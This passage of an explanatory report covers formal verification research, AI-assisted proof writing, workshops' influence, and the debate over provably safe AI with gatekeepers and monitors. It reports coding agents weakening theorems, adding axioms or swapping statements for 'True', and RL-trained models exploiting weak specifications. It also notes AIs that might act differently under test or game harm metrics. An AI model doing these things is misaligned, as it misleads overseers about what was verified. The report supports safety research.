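Together with the ordering requirement, this leaves (1, 2, 3) as the only possible answer.

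Training can make such gaps worse, because rewarding a model for every verified program favours the easiest program that passes. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models this way on Dafny problems. The average reward rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent, but Tan found that the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. After Tan removed problems vulnerable to this and let the model respond to the verifier's errors, training raised the success rate from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent. Because the problems had changed, these figures do not show how much of the first gain was spurious.

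An agent may also change the theorem itself. Yao and colleagues saw coding agents add an axiom that settled the problem or weaken the statement they were supposed to prove. The change can be hard to spot. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) gives the example of redefining "greatest element of a set" to mean any element of the set, which makes the theorem much easier to prove but leaves it looking the same.

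Evaluators can prevent this by locking the statement and its definitions and allowing only approved axioms. In Lwin's tests, the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex completed 93 to 100 of 100 software proofs under the benchmark's own axiom rules, but only 82 to 89 under stricter ones. Some lemmas already in the projects depended on unproved steps.

Locking a statement does not help if it was wrong from the start. When Wang and colleagues' agents first translated CompCert, they replaced 1,091 theorem statements with "True", which is trivial to prove. The Lean files still compiled, but other agents found the errors by comparing the statements with the originals before the main proof work began.

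People make mistakes in specifications too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a Lean benchmark. For each CLEVER problem, a model turns an English description into a specification, writes a program and proves that the program meets a specification written by a person. They gave all 161 problems to three AI agents, one each running on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The agents identified errors in 80 of the human-written specifications, and CLEVER's authors reviewed and accepted every finding.

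In 48 of the 80, the error was in how the author wrote the idea in Lean. Fifteen used "and" where they needed "if … then". For instance, no program can satisfy "the list is not empty and the result is its largest item" for every list, because some lists are empty. A program can satisfy the corrected version, "if the list is not empty, then the result is its largest item".

A weak specification is more dangerous than an impossible one because the proof succeeds instead of failing. The Claude agent proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed specifications, and the other two agents did so against 33 and 24. Attempts to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the errors, while comparing the human specification with one that an agent had written independently exposed most of them.

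The agents were good at writing specifications. Over several runs, Claude produced an acceptable one for 159 of the 161 problems, though this count relies largely on the agents' own judgement. CLEVER accepts a specification only if the model proves it equivalent to the human one. Claude did this for only 65 of the 80 problems with sound human specifications, partly because the English was ambiguous. Equivalence can also be misleading, because two specifications that no program can satisfy count as equivalent.

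Ye and colleagues let agents report a faulty specification by proving that no program can satisfy it. These proofs revealed several errors that human reviewers had missed. This method would not catch the weak sorting specification, because programs can easily satisfy it. An engineer could catch that flaw by checking whether the specification accepts two different outputs for the same input. The ordering rule alone accepts both the empty list and (1, 2, 3). This check is less useful for a route planner, which may have many good answers.

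### How the workshops have responded

In an invited talk at the 2025 ACL2 Workshop, Swarat Chaudhuri of the University of Texas and Google DeepMind argued that machine learning could help with writing specifications and automating proofs, two old obstacles to formal methods. Benchmarks since then support the claim about proofs more strongly than the one about specifications.

Zeke Medley and Panagiotis Manolios gave a more cautious talk, according to the ACL2 Workshop's abstracts. They tested leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on two exams and a homework from a first-year Northeastern University logic course that uses a version of ACL2. The models scored close to the average student on the exams but did poorly on the homework, which was on proving that functions terminate.

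Models have since become much better at related problems. EasyProver solved all but three of the 600 problems in Xu and colleagues' benchmark, which includes 81 conditions about loops, including whether they terminate. But EasyProver worked in Lean, and none of these benchmarks tests ACL2. ACL2 may be harder for models because users guide it mostly by choosing lemmas rather than writing out each step. For its 2026 edition, the ACL2 Workshop added its rule on disclosing substantial AI use.

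FMAS has treated AI both as something to verify and as a tool for formal methods. Participants discussed this use in 2024, and in 2025 Ferrando proposed combining language models with monitors. Neither the discussion nor the proposal included experiments, so FMAS has so far mainly raised questions about how to use these models safely.

Larger conferences have given the subject more time. According to NFM 2026's *Keynote Speakers* (2026), Clark Barrett of Stanford University was to present a platform for AI-assisted verification in Lean at NASA's formal methods symposium, and Hadas Kress-Gazit of Cornell University was to ask what formal methods can do for robots controlled by generative AI. The industry programme of FM 2026, a conference in Tokyo, included talks on using AI to write specifications from aerospace requirements and to check automotive requirements.

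### What cheaper proofs change for robots

Proofs that take little human effort make it practical to verify parts of a robot that were never worth a specialist's time. For example, the proof about drones sharing a patrol still depends on a condition that the team left unproved because proving it would be tedious. Tedium is a much weaker reason to leave a condition unproved when a model can do the work.

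Verification could also move closer to the real code. The debris-removal team rewrote its Python by hand in Dafny, so its proofs covered a simplified copy. Ganguly and colleagues automatically translated Rust programs into Lean and compared the outputs of the two versions. This worked for 2,045 of 2,356 puzzles, but they had chosen puzzles that needed only one self-contained function. A robot's programs exchange messages and control motors, which makes them much harder to translate.

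With language models, engineers could update a proof whenever they change the software. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra spent 24 hours improving the Lean version of CompCert. Programs compiled with the improved version ran in 11.7 per cent less time than those from the original compiler, and the correctness theorem still held. A robot maker might use the same approach to keep a braking program verified through frequent updates.

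The specifications still need careful reading. Ye and colleagues reviewed all 2,705 of their specifications by hand. At ten minutes each, that would take about 450 hours, and a reviewer can still miss a logical error, such as an "and" that should be an "if".

Making proofs easier to produce does not provide a formula for which images show a pedestrian, and someone still has to measure how a car's brakes perform on a wet road. Descriptions of hardware can also be wrong. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the RISC-V model they were using, even though the organisation that maintains the standard has adopted that model. The model is based on a written standard, whereas engineers who model pedestrians have to rely on observation.

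## What can be shown about the workshops' influence

The researchers who present at FMAS and the ACL2 Workshop might have done the same work if neither meeting existed. The programmes alone therefore can't show that the workshops changed anything, and each kind of influence needs its own evidence:

| Possible influence | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Setting topics | A subject grows elsewhere after the workshop takes it up, and later papers cite the workshop's |
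| Spreading tools | People who did not write a tool use it in their own projects |
| Training newcomers | First-time authors stay in the field or take its methods to an employer |
| Creating shared artefacts | Other people build on the proofs, benchmarks or data |
| Reaching industry | Companies use the methods on products and say they learned of them through the workshop |

Researchers have collected some relevant data, mostly for other purposes.

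### Topics in the research literature

*Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi, Farrell and Luckcuck, 2025) provides the broadest data on topics. It surveys papers from 2007 to 2024 that apply formal methods to mobile robots. Farrell and Luckcuck are founders of FMAS. The searches returned 20,764 results. Removing duplicates and filtering by keyword left 428 papers, and closer reading reduced these to 181.

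Model checking appeared in 130 of the 181 papers, runtime verification in 24 and theorem proving in 18. Some papers used *formal synthesis*, in which software generates a plan or a controller from the specification instead of checking an existing one. It produced plans in 17 papers and controllers in 15. Learned components featured in 31 papers. The number of such papers per year has tended to rise since 2018 but has never exceeded six.

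About 17 per cent of the papers combined several formal approaches, up from 13 per cent in the earlier survey by Luckcuck and colleagues, a difference of about seven papers. The two surveys also searched in different ways, and the new one includes the whole period covered by the earlier one, so the figures can't be used to compare an earlier period with a later one.

Azaiez and colleagues write that work on robots has led to a sub-field called Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems, with a link to the FMAS website, and that many conferences have since held special tracks. They do not test whether the workshop caused any of this. The dates in their data suggest that it did not start the main trends. Papers on runtime verification became much more common from 2013, six years before the first FMAS, and at least one paper a year has combined methods since 2009. The workshop may still have encouraged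 such work later.

The choice of search terms affects the counts. Azaiez and colleagues searched for "model checking", "runtime verification" and "theorem proving" by name, but not for reachability analysis or barrier certificates. A paper on either of those would turn up only if it also used a phrase such as "formal verification". The team acknowledges that it can't compare the three named techniques with methods it did not search for.

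The choice of databases matters even more for judging the workshops. The five leading venues were two robotics conferences (IROS and ICRA), two on self-adaptive systems and software agents (SEAMS and AAMAS), and FormaliSE, the only formal methods venue. This is weaker evidence that formal methods have reached roboticists than it appears, because about 95 per cent of the initial results came from the digital libraries of the ACM and the IEEE, which publish the proceedings of the robotics and agent conferences. The team left out the library of Springer, a major publisher of formal methods conferences, because it did not allow bulk export of results.

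FMAS and the ACL2 Workshop publish in EPTCS, which belongs to neither the ACM nor the IEEE. Their papers could enter the survey mainly through Google Scholar, where the export tool stopped at 999 results. Their absence from the top five is therefore almost no evidence of how influential they are. A better test would be to trace citations of FMAS papers and see whether people outside the workshop's community used the ideas.

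### What different formats leave behind

The influence of FMAS's discussion notes is hard to trace, because someone who takes an idea from a photographed whiteboard may have nothing to cite. The influence of the ACL2 Workshop's proof files is easier to trace, because each file names the other files it loads, so anyone can count how many depend on a given file.

In a competition such as VNN-COMP, a newcomer can find out within a year whether a new tool works, as the two developers of Vibecheck did. But entrants also have a reason to concentrate on whatever earns points, and a problem that nobody can turn into a benchmark may get less attention.

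FoMLAS, the workshop on systems that use machine learning, let authors present work without publishing it there. *FoMLAS2023* (Amir, Isac and colleagues, 2023) lists 14 accepted papers, only six of which appear in the proceedings. This suits people who want early comments on a paper they intend for a larger conference, but it leaves a less complete record of the workshop.

Its successor is the Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV), which also replaced a workshop called WOLVERINE. According to Giacobbe and Lukina's *Preface* (2026), the 2025 meeting hosted VNN-COMP, held round-table discussions after the invited talks and showed more than 20 posters, some of them on unfinished work. It accepted 13 of 28 submissions, and the proceedings also contain four papers about the competition. A year later there were 34 submissions, according to Schweitzer Online's *AI Verification* (2026). Because SAIV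 includes both the competition and the papers, people who build verifiers and people who propose new uses for them attend the same meeting.

SAIV and FMAS both meet alongside formal methods conferences, though, so they mostly attract people who already know the subject. OVERLAY's *International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and fOrmal VERification, Logic, Automata, and sYnthesis* (2025) announced a workshop at a European AI conference that asked for only five pages and welcomed talks on results that had appeared elsewhere. An AI researcher already at the conference could attend without extra travel or a new result. FMAS could try the same at a robotics conference.

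### The argument that no community could form

The ACL2 library bears on an old dispute about whether people can share program proofs. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. The author explains the proof to colleagues, referees examine it, and readers restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other proofs. Mathematicians took 11 years to find the flaw in an 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture, but they do find such flaws because they read and use one another's work.

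De Millo and colleagues thought that program verifications could never go through this process. A verification would be long and shallow, so nobody would want to read it. They also saw no reason why a verification should carry over to a program that differed by a single line, and real programs change constantly. Nobody would then have a motive to study or borrow anyone else's verification, so, they wrote, "no community could develop."

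The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied in a letter to the editor of the same journal. He later wrote that the paper had made excellent observations but drawn wrong conclusions from them, partly because it treated the views of verification's most naive supporters as the only alternative to ignoring verification.

The prediction about a community was wrong. Hunt, Kaufmann and colleagues (2016), in *Industrial Hardware and Software Verification with ACL2*, counted 5,780 books containing about 123,000 theorems from many users. The community is small, however, and Open Hub's *Community ACL2 System and Books* lists 26 current contributors.

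At least one company has also managed to verify programs that keep changing. Centaur's engineers altered their processor designs every day and reran the proofs every night. Moore and Heule report in *Industrial Use of ACL2* that the company used about 150 processors for the nightly runs. If a change broke a proof, the engineers knew by the next morning and could repair either the proof or the design.

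The evidence on borrowing is mixed. Centaur distributes its tools for Verilog, a language for describing circuits, through the library, and Intel and Oracle have used them. But in *ACL2(ml)*, Heras and Komendantskaya (2014) used machine learning to search the library's 23,290 definitions and found 981 groups of similar functions. In 79 per cent of the groups, the same function appeared repeatedly in different books or versions of a single library, and one function, fl, had 108 definitions.

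Some of this repetition may be deliberate, since keeping an old version of a library lets old proofs keep working. That does not explain the 5 per cent of groups in which separate libraries defined the same function. The unicode and security libraries, for example, define the same character conversion under different names. Their users probably did not know of each other's work, which is closer to what De Millo and colleagues expected.

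De Millo and colleagues were also right that people don't read most verifications. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not have to read the 1.6 million lines of proof for their operating system. But an unread proof can still deserve confidence if a sound program has checked it and anyone can run the check again. People do have to read the specification. De Millo and colleagues pointed out that the step from an informal requirement to a formal one must itself be informal, and no proof checker has removed that difficulty. The flawed specifications in the CLEVER benchmark are recent examples.

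The sociologist Donald MacKenzie examined the wider dispute in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), which draws on interviews with many of those involved. According to the review in American Scientist (2002), MacKenzie returns repeatedly to the question of whether proof is an exercise in logic or a way for people to reach agreement, and he lets both sides state their case. ACL2's users rely on both. The prover checks the logic, but it has no small core that a sceptic could inspect, so confidence in it rests partly on social grounds, namely decades of use and its developers' reputation.

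In another review of the book, the software researcher Alex Groce writes that the 1979 paper, which argued that no community could form, probably contributed to a "proof winter" in research funding. If so, the paper made it harder for such a community to form. Groce also thinks that model checkers and other lightweight methods have since answered some of the paper's points.

### How ACL2 reached industry

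Companies were using ACL2 before its first workshop in 1999. Hunt and colleagues trace this to Computational Logic, Inc., which opened in 1987 to bring verification to industry. Its staff used the prover on a Motorola signal processor in 1993 and on AMD's K5 in 1995. When the company closed in the late 1990s, ACL2 users moved to its clients, including AMD, Motorola, IBM and Rockwell Collins, and former Computational Logic staff led many of the later projects there. The workshop may have kept these people in touch, but it did not introduce their employers to the prover.

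There is also a little evidence about newcomers. In 2007 Centaur challenged Warren Hunt to verify a circuit that adds floating-point numbers. Hunt and a graduate student, Sol Swords, took about nine months and found a bug in its 80-bit arithmetic. Swords later became one of the main contributors to ACL2 and its library. *What's New in the Community Books Since the ACL2-2020 Workshop* (Bapanapally, Chau and colleagues, 2022) lists his employer as Intel, and three years later Coglio and colleagues list it as Arm. One career is weak evidence of the workshop's influence, since the university and Centaur probably mattered more. Following every first-time author would show how many newcomers stay.

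Industry has influenced the prover in return. Between May 2009 and 2016, Centaur requested 251 of the roughly 1,000 changes made to ACL2, including 72 bug fixes. Moore and Heule report that companies complained most often about ACL2's speed, its awkwardness as a scripting language and its lack of graphics. They rarely complained about the limits of its logic, which tend to concern academics more.

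In a 2017 paper, Hunt, Kaufmann, Moore and Anna Slobodova credit ACL2's users as well as its technical features. Members of the community took on industrial projects even though they often could not publish much about them, so counting papers would underestimate ACL2's influence on industry. But these accounts come from people who develop or promote the prover, and they don't include the number of companies that tried it and gave up. FMAS is 20 years younger than the ACL2 workshop and publishes few experience reports, so there is much less evidence about its effect on companies.

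### Barriers to adoption and the PROVERS programme

Surveys of engineers and specialists agree fairly well on why formal methods remain uncommon. *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* covered 31 people at nine American organisations, including Boeing, NASA and the FAA. The most common barriers concerned education, followed by tools, then matters such as contracts, schedules and staff turnover. Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020) questioned 130 prominent specialists for *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), an interview study of industry and academia, reports that its findings match theirs on the main obstacles, which are lack of expertise, tools that are hard to use and poor performance.

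Such surveys record the opinions of specialists who have a stake in the subject, so they do not establish that formal methods would be worthwhile if the barriers to using them were removed. Gleirscher and colleagues found little strong evidence that the methods were effective in practice, and few studies that compared projects that used them with projects that did not.

The US agency DARPA is funding the PROVERS programme to lower the barriers. The programme aims to develop tools that help ordinary software engineers design systems that are easy to verify, and to reduce the work of repairing proofs (DARPA, 2023). One of its main targets is therefore the problem of changing programs, which De Millo and colleagues thought fatal.

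As part of PROVERS, Li, Lam and colleagues asked engineers at the defence company BAE Systems which formal methods tools they would accept (*Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase*, 2026). The engineers had little interest in learning a new specification language, so the team ruled out ACL2 and similar provers from the start. The team also excluded academic papers from its search for tools, because few papers linked to a tool and many of the links no longer worked. Missing and broken links limit how far workshop papers can spread the tools they describe.

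The team then tried some of the remaining tools. One needed seven lines of annotations to verify a five-line loop that adds the numbers from 0 to 9, and some of those annotations stated things any programmer would find obvious. Language models could now write many of these annotations.

Tools that needed no annotations created a different burden, together producing more than 160,000 warnings about the company's code, a quarter of them in libraries. On a small program with several known bugs, one tool found nothing, while another gave 17 warnings but missed a memory leak.

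Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace leads a PROVERS team that combines the Rust language, the seL4 kernel and contracts between components. In the abstract of a talk at FORCE (2026), a workshop on verifying systems piece by piece, Cofer says that big technology companies already use formal methods at scale but that barriers remain in defence and aerospace. The team is building the tools into the automatic pipelines that engineers already use to compile and test their software, so that proofs can run alongside ordinary tests.

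Hardin (2025) lists the project's main tools, including AGREE, which tested the drone patrol protocol, and the provers Isabelle and Rocq. ACL2 is not on the list, although Hardin has presented work with it at the ACL2 Workshop. Even a company with an experienced ACL2 user may choose other tools for a project meant for engineers without that experience.

Better tools alone may not lead to wider use of formal methods. In a presentation on US defence work, Shull (2026) also blames a shortage of specialists in government, a mistaken belief that the methods always cost too much, and the lack of a clear policy rewarding their use. Cofer's abstract describes tools and planned demonstrations but gives no figures for adoption. Continued use of the tools by engineers without special training after DARPA's funding ended would be convincing evidence.

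## The dispute over how far proofs can make AI safe

The PROVERS teams want ordinary engineers to be able to verify ordinary software. Some AI researchers are much more ambitious and want to use proofs to keep AI systems under control even if the systems become more capable than people. Critics reply that such proofs will cover only software, because nobody can describe the rest of the world precisely enough.

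### Provably safe systems

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) presents the boldest case for using proofs to make AI safe. It argues that people don't need to trust an AI, because no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. People can instead demand a proof that its program obeys certain rules, and check the proof with simple, reliable software.

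The plan builds on *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro extend this idea to physical machines. Graphics processors would run only programs with valid proofs, DNA synthesisers would make only sequences with a proof of safety, and drones would not take off without one. A terrorist group that used AI to design and spread a virus would have to get past all these checks. Governments would make such hardware compulsory, much as they require drug companies to show that a medicine is safe before selling it.

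Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the verified programs will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy. Instead, a network would learn a task, other tools would turn what it learned into ordinary code, and AI would write the proof. People would still decide what the code must do. The forecast about proofs has held up well, since language models now write very long ones. But the most capable AI systems are still neural networks, far larger than any that verifiers can handle.

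The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI" (AI with general abilities like a person's). Even if no other method could guarantee control, this one might not guarantee it either.

### World model, specification and verifier

Tegmark and Omohundro then joined 15 other researchers in a broader proposal. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call an AI system *guaranteed safe* if it has a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts:

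- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces evidence, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

Formal guarantees usually take this form, but the model may have to cover far more of the world than a robot's brakes. "Safety" here means any important requirement, not only the class of properties that Alpern and Schneider defined.

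Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot provide enough confidence in dangerous systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users bypassed its safeguards within a day of release. An AI might also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

The proposal ranks versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table gives some of the levels:

| | World model (0–5) | Specification (0–7) | Verifier (0–10) |
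|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0: assumptions hidden in the training data | 0: no specification | 0: no quantitative guarantee |
| Weak | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 2: ordinary language, interpreted by an AI | 2: a standard set of tests |
| Middle | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: logic, with neural networks defining some concepts | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
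| Strong | 4: models proved consistent with the laws of physics | 6: comprehensive rules written by hand | 9: a proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| Top | 5: no model, because the requirement must hold in every possible world | 7: everything people might want | 10: a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. The proof about the braking car reaches level 9, but its specification, which concerns a single line on the road, is only at level 3. The highest level is suitable for a sorting program, which can return a sorted list in every possible world, but not for a car, which cannot always avoid a collision when its brakes fail.

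The proposal's examples vary just as widely. One is translating programs from C to Rust without changing what they do. Another is medical diagnosis, for which the world model would include a model of the human body.

### From the program to the machine

An algorithm is a logical structure, so deduction can establish facts about it. But a program controls a physical machine, and James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that no deduction can guarantee how the machine will behave. For example, a transistor can fail even if the proof is correct.

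In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the same journal, critics replied that Fetzer had misrepresented the goal of verification, which was not an absolute guarantee. That is a good defence of seL4, whose developers list what their proofs assume, and of Dalrymple and colleagues, whose guarantees are relative to a world model. But Fetzer's objection still applies to Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that breaking the rules would be "provably physically impossible" for their hardware.

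Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, adds a practical difficulty. Even if a DNA synthesiser came with a valid proof that it cannot make anything harmful, the buyer would still have to know that the machine they received is the one the proof describes, with no manufacturing defect or hidden back door. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot see which program is running. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would require continuous physical inspection, which leading AI companies are unlikely to accept.

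Dalrymple and colleagues suggest sensors that erase their secret keys if anyone tampers with them. These would protect a correctly built machine, but an inspector would still have to confirm that the machine was built correctly. Nora Ammann, who helped write the 2024 proposal, treats this problem as unsolved. Her *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan for a British research programme, lists among its open challenges how an outsider can know that a proof is about the system in question.

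### Modelling enough of the world

Dickson mainly objects that proofs work on symbols, and nobody can turn enough of the world into symbols. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers had verified that design faults in its software would not make it fail, but they had proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50 to 40 per cent.

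Biology is harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that proving a virus harmless would mean simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed data about its initial state. Google scientists took years to map a millionth of a human brain, and the work produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce 1.4 million petabytes.

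Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be imprecise and still be sound. A model that implies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be correct even if nobody knows whether the temperature is 20 or 45. Initial conditions can also be given as a range, which answers the objection about them for many systems, because an engineer can tell that a tank is half full without locating every molecule of water.

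However, ranges can be too wide to be useful, as they were when interval arithmetic was used to track the lane-keeping vehicle. A commenter on Ammann's essay calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. That seems too sweeping, since engineers already have such models for brakes and aircraft. Cases that involve people or biology are harder, and neither side offers a working example for them.

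Dickson also says that most supporters expect to guarantee failure rates of zero. Dalrymple and colleagues accept weaker guarantees, such as an upper limit on the probability of failure, and they show how to allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

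With ε = 0.0001, the formula gives 99 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 10,000, which a system taking one step a second would complete in under three hours. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time and shutting it down unless somebody verifies it again. Engineers can estimate ε from a machine's operating records, but these are a poor guide if an attacker is looking for the situations that the model gets wrong.

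Another reply is to prove something narrower. A reader of Dickson's essay points out that Dalrymple and colleagues mention synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. A machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and a proof could show that it never makes anything on the list. This proof would not require a simulated body, but it would not cover a dangerous virus that nobody has listed. The 2024 proposal also aims to prove that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit, and this broader aim is the one Dickson attacks.

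Dalrymple and colleagues also argue more generally that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a guarantee has to cover every plan the AI might try, while an attacker needs only one that works. The AI's knowledge may also take a form that people cannot audit.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe AGI is feasible. He thinks that a proof might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories, and that nobody could prove in advance that a realistic system would keep its original goals. The point about physics is weak, because current theories are extremely accurate in everyday conditions. The point about goals is stronger, but engineers can sometimes use a design like Simplex, which needs no proof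 about the AI's goals.

### Specifying harm

Even a perfect world model would not specify which outcomes are acceptable. Dickson gives the example of a chatbot that must not spread misinformation. A genuine photograph presented out of context can mislead people, so a rule against false statements would not be enough.

Dalrymple and colleagues agree that "harm" is vague and that people will dispute borderline cases. They also warn against simple substitutes. If engineers measured harm by the number of complaints, an AI could improve its score by making it harder to complain. Among other approaches, they suggest using a neural network to define a difficult concept within a logical formula. The proof would then show that the system avoids whatever the network classifies as harm, so a mistake in the network would become a mistake in the specification.

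Ammann's 2026 plan includes limits on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. For software that dispatches ambulances, this comparison would separate deaths the software caused from those that would have happened anyway. But somebody still has to list the harmful outcomes and decide how much risk is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally make that decision collectively. They add, correctly, that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the AI should do. However, most of those approaches do not promise a guarantee.

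### A water tank and an internet agent

The objections are much stronger for some systems than for others. Suppose an AI controls the pump that fills a town's water tank. The tank has an area of 100 square metres, and the pump delivers at most 0.5 cubic metres a second. A small verified program, the *gatekeeper*, checks the level once a minute and can switch off the pump, which takes up to 20 seconds to stop.

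Nobody can predict exactly how much water the town will use, but the model can allow for any amount, including none. In the worst case, the pump runs at full power for 80 seconds and adds 40 cubic metres, which raises the level by 0.4 metres. If the gauge is accurate to 0.05 metres, the tank will never overflow, whatever the AI does, as long as the gatekeeper lets the pump run only when the reading shows at least 0.45 metres of free space.

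The proof assumes that the pump stops on command and that water enters the tank only through the pump. If the tank is open to the rain, it could overflow after the gatekeeper has stopped the pump. A monitor could detect that the level was rising with the pump off and open a drain. Monitoring can therefore be useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on assumptions and a monitor can check some of them. This contradicts the claim, in the comment that calls useful models "risible", that monitoring would be pointless if people really had a guarantee.

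Suppose a general-purpose AI agent handles a company's purchases and email. A gatekeeper could limit its spending to £500 a day, and engineers could prove that no sequence of payment requests gets round the limit. They could also prove that the agent cannot read certain files without a password. Both proofs concern software with precise rules.

An email is different because its effects depend on the reader. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by a set of possible behaviours, without predicting which one will occur. If the set contains everything a reader might do, it includes harmful reactions to any message, and the gatekeeper has to block all email. To let any email through, the engineers have to rule out some reactions, but nobody has a reliable theory of which ones can be ruled out. In another comment on Ammann's essay, someone asks how anyone could produce a sound model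 of human psychology.

| Premise | Water tank | Internet agent |
|---|---|---|
| The machine matches the one in the proof | Engineers can inspect and test it | The operator can check its own servers, but outsiders cannot |
| The model covers everything relevant | Yes, if it includes every source of water | Only for payments, passwords and similar software |
| The starting state is known well enough | Yes, from a gauge with a known error | For accounts and permissions, but not for what people believe |
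| The specification captures the harm | Yes, for overflow | For overspending, but not for deception |
| A safe fallback exists | Usually, by stopping the pump | Not after the agent has sent a harmful message |

The tank can satisfy every premise because its designers limited what the AI can do. The agent satisfies the premises only at a few interfaces, and part of its value comes from what it does beyond those interfaces.

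### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded a large test of these ideas since mid-2024. The programme, Safeguarded AI, has £59 million and is due to end in late 2027. David Dalrymple, the lead author of the 2024 proposal, was its first director. In its original description of the programme, ARIA promised to develop the safety standards needed for "transformational AI". Dalrymple planned to build a gatekeeper for powerful AI and show that it worked in real industries, to help persuade the world to use powerful AI only through such gatekeepers.

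ARIA lists 22 funded projects on theory, including new ways to describe uncertainty and to certify neural controllers. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced that its researchers would lead two of nine projects on safety-critical applications.

The plan then changed twice. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million competition to develop the machine-learning part. According to the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple had told colleagues that they would probably choose none of the applicants. Ordinary AI models were improving so fast that many of the abilities the programme needed would soon exist anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for modelling and proof.

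ARIA later dropped the second phase of its work on physical applications in favour of cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had aimed to offer a safer alternative to general access to powerful AI. Developers had since made such AI openly available. Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, also judged in the May 2026 plan that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

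ARIA attributed these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to a failure to model physical systems, so they do not show that Dickson was right. However, the programme will now produce less evidence on that question than originally planned. The two sides also disagree least about cybersecurity. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the critic Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly welcomes verified software but says it is no substitute for work on AI safety.

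There is good evidence that verified software can resist attack. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) cites HACMS, a DARPA programme that ran from 2012 to 2017. Its teams built verified flight software, including some for a crewed helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it. The labour required for such work limited its use. Verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. Kaashoek and Zeldovich later used AI agents to verify the somewhat smaller xv6 with far less labour.

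Ammann also describes how the Lean FRO, which develops the prover Lean, used general-purpose AI to rewrite the compression library zlib. The new version comes with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. This is a useful result about software found on almost every computer, but a program that left every file at its original size could satisfy the same theorem.

By December 2026, ARIA had chosen eight cybersecurity projects to share £22 million. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Ammann's call for proposals described eight-week rounds of work, with independent attackers testing each round's results. Innovate UK Business Connect advertised another round of applications, with £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team.

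The programme's published results are more modest so far. One of the application teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. ARIA says it is still building and testing its main toolkit, and its programme page describes no AI system in regular use with the kind of guarantee the programme set out to demonstrate.

### A more modest aim

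The FMAS and AREA researchers expect less from proofs. In their 2026 report, Farrell and colleagues say the assurance of autonomous systems "remains unresolved" and recommend formal methods for the parts that suit them, alongside other evidence.

The developers of the mine-inspection drone, for example, listed hazards such as flying too close to a wall or, at worst, causing an explosion. They derived safety requirements from the list, analysed how one failure might lead to others, and tested the drone in a laboratory and in a simulated mine with people in it. A proof could support one claim in such a case, perhaps that the software always chooses a route back that the drone has already flown, but it could not show that the route was still clear.

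For the water tank, the two approaches lead to much the same design, because Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitors and backup controllers. They differ more over the internet agent. Farrell and colleagues' approach would let a reviewer weigh a mixture of evidence, even if no proof covered the agent's most important effects. Dalrymple and colleagues want the developers of sufficiently dangerous AI to demonstrate a quantitative guarantee before using it. If nobody can produce one for a general-purpose agent, that rule would effectively ban the most dangerous agents. Some supporters might welcome a ban, but they would then have to justify it by how dangerous the agents are rather than by what proofs can do.
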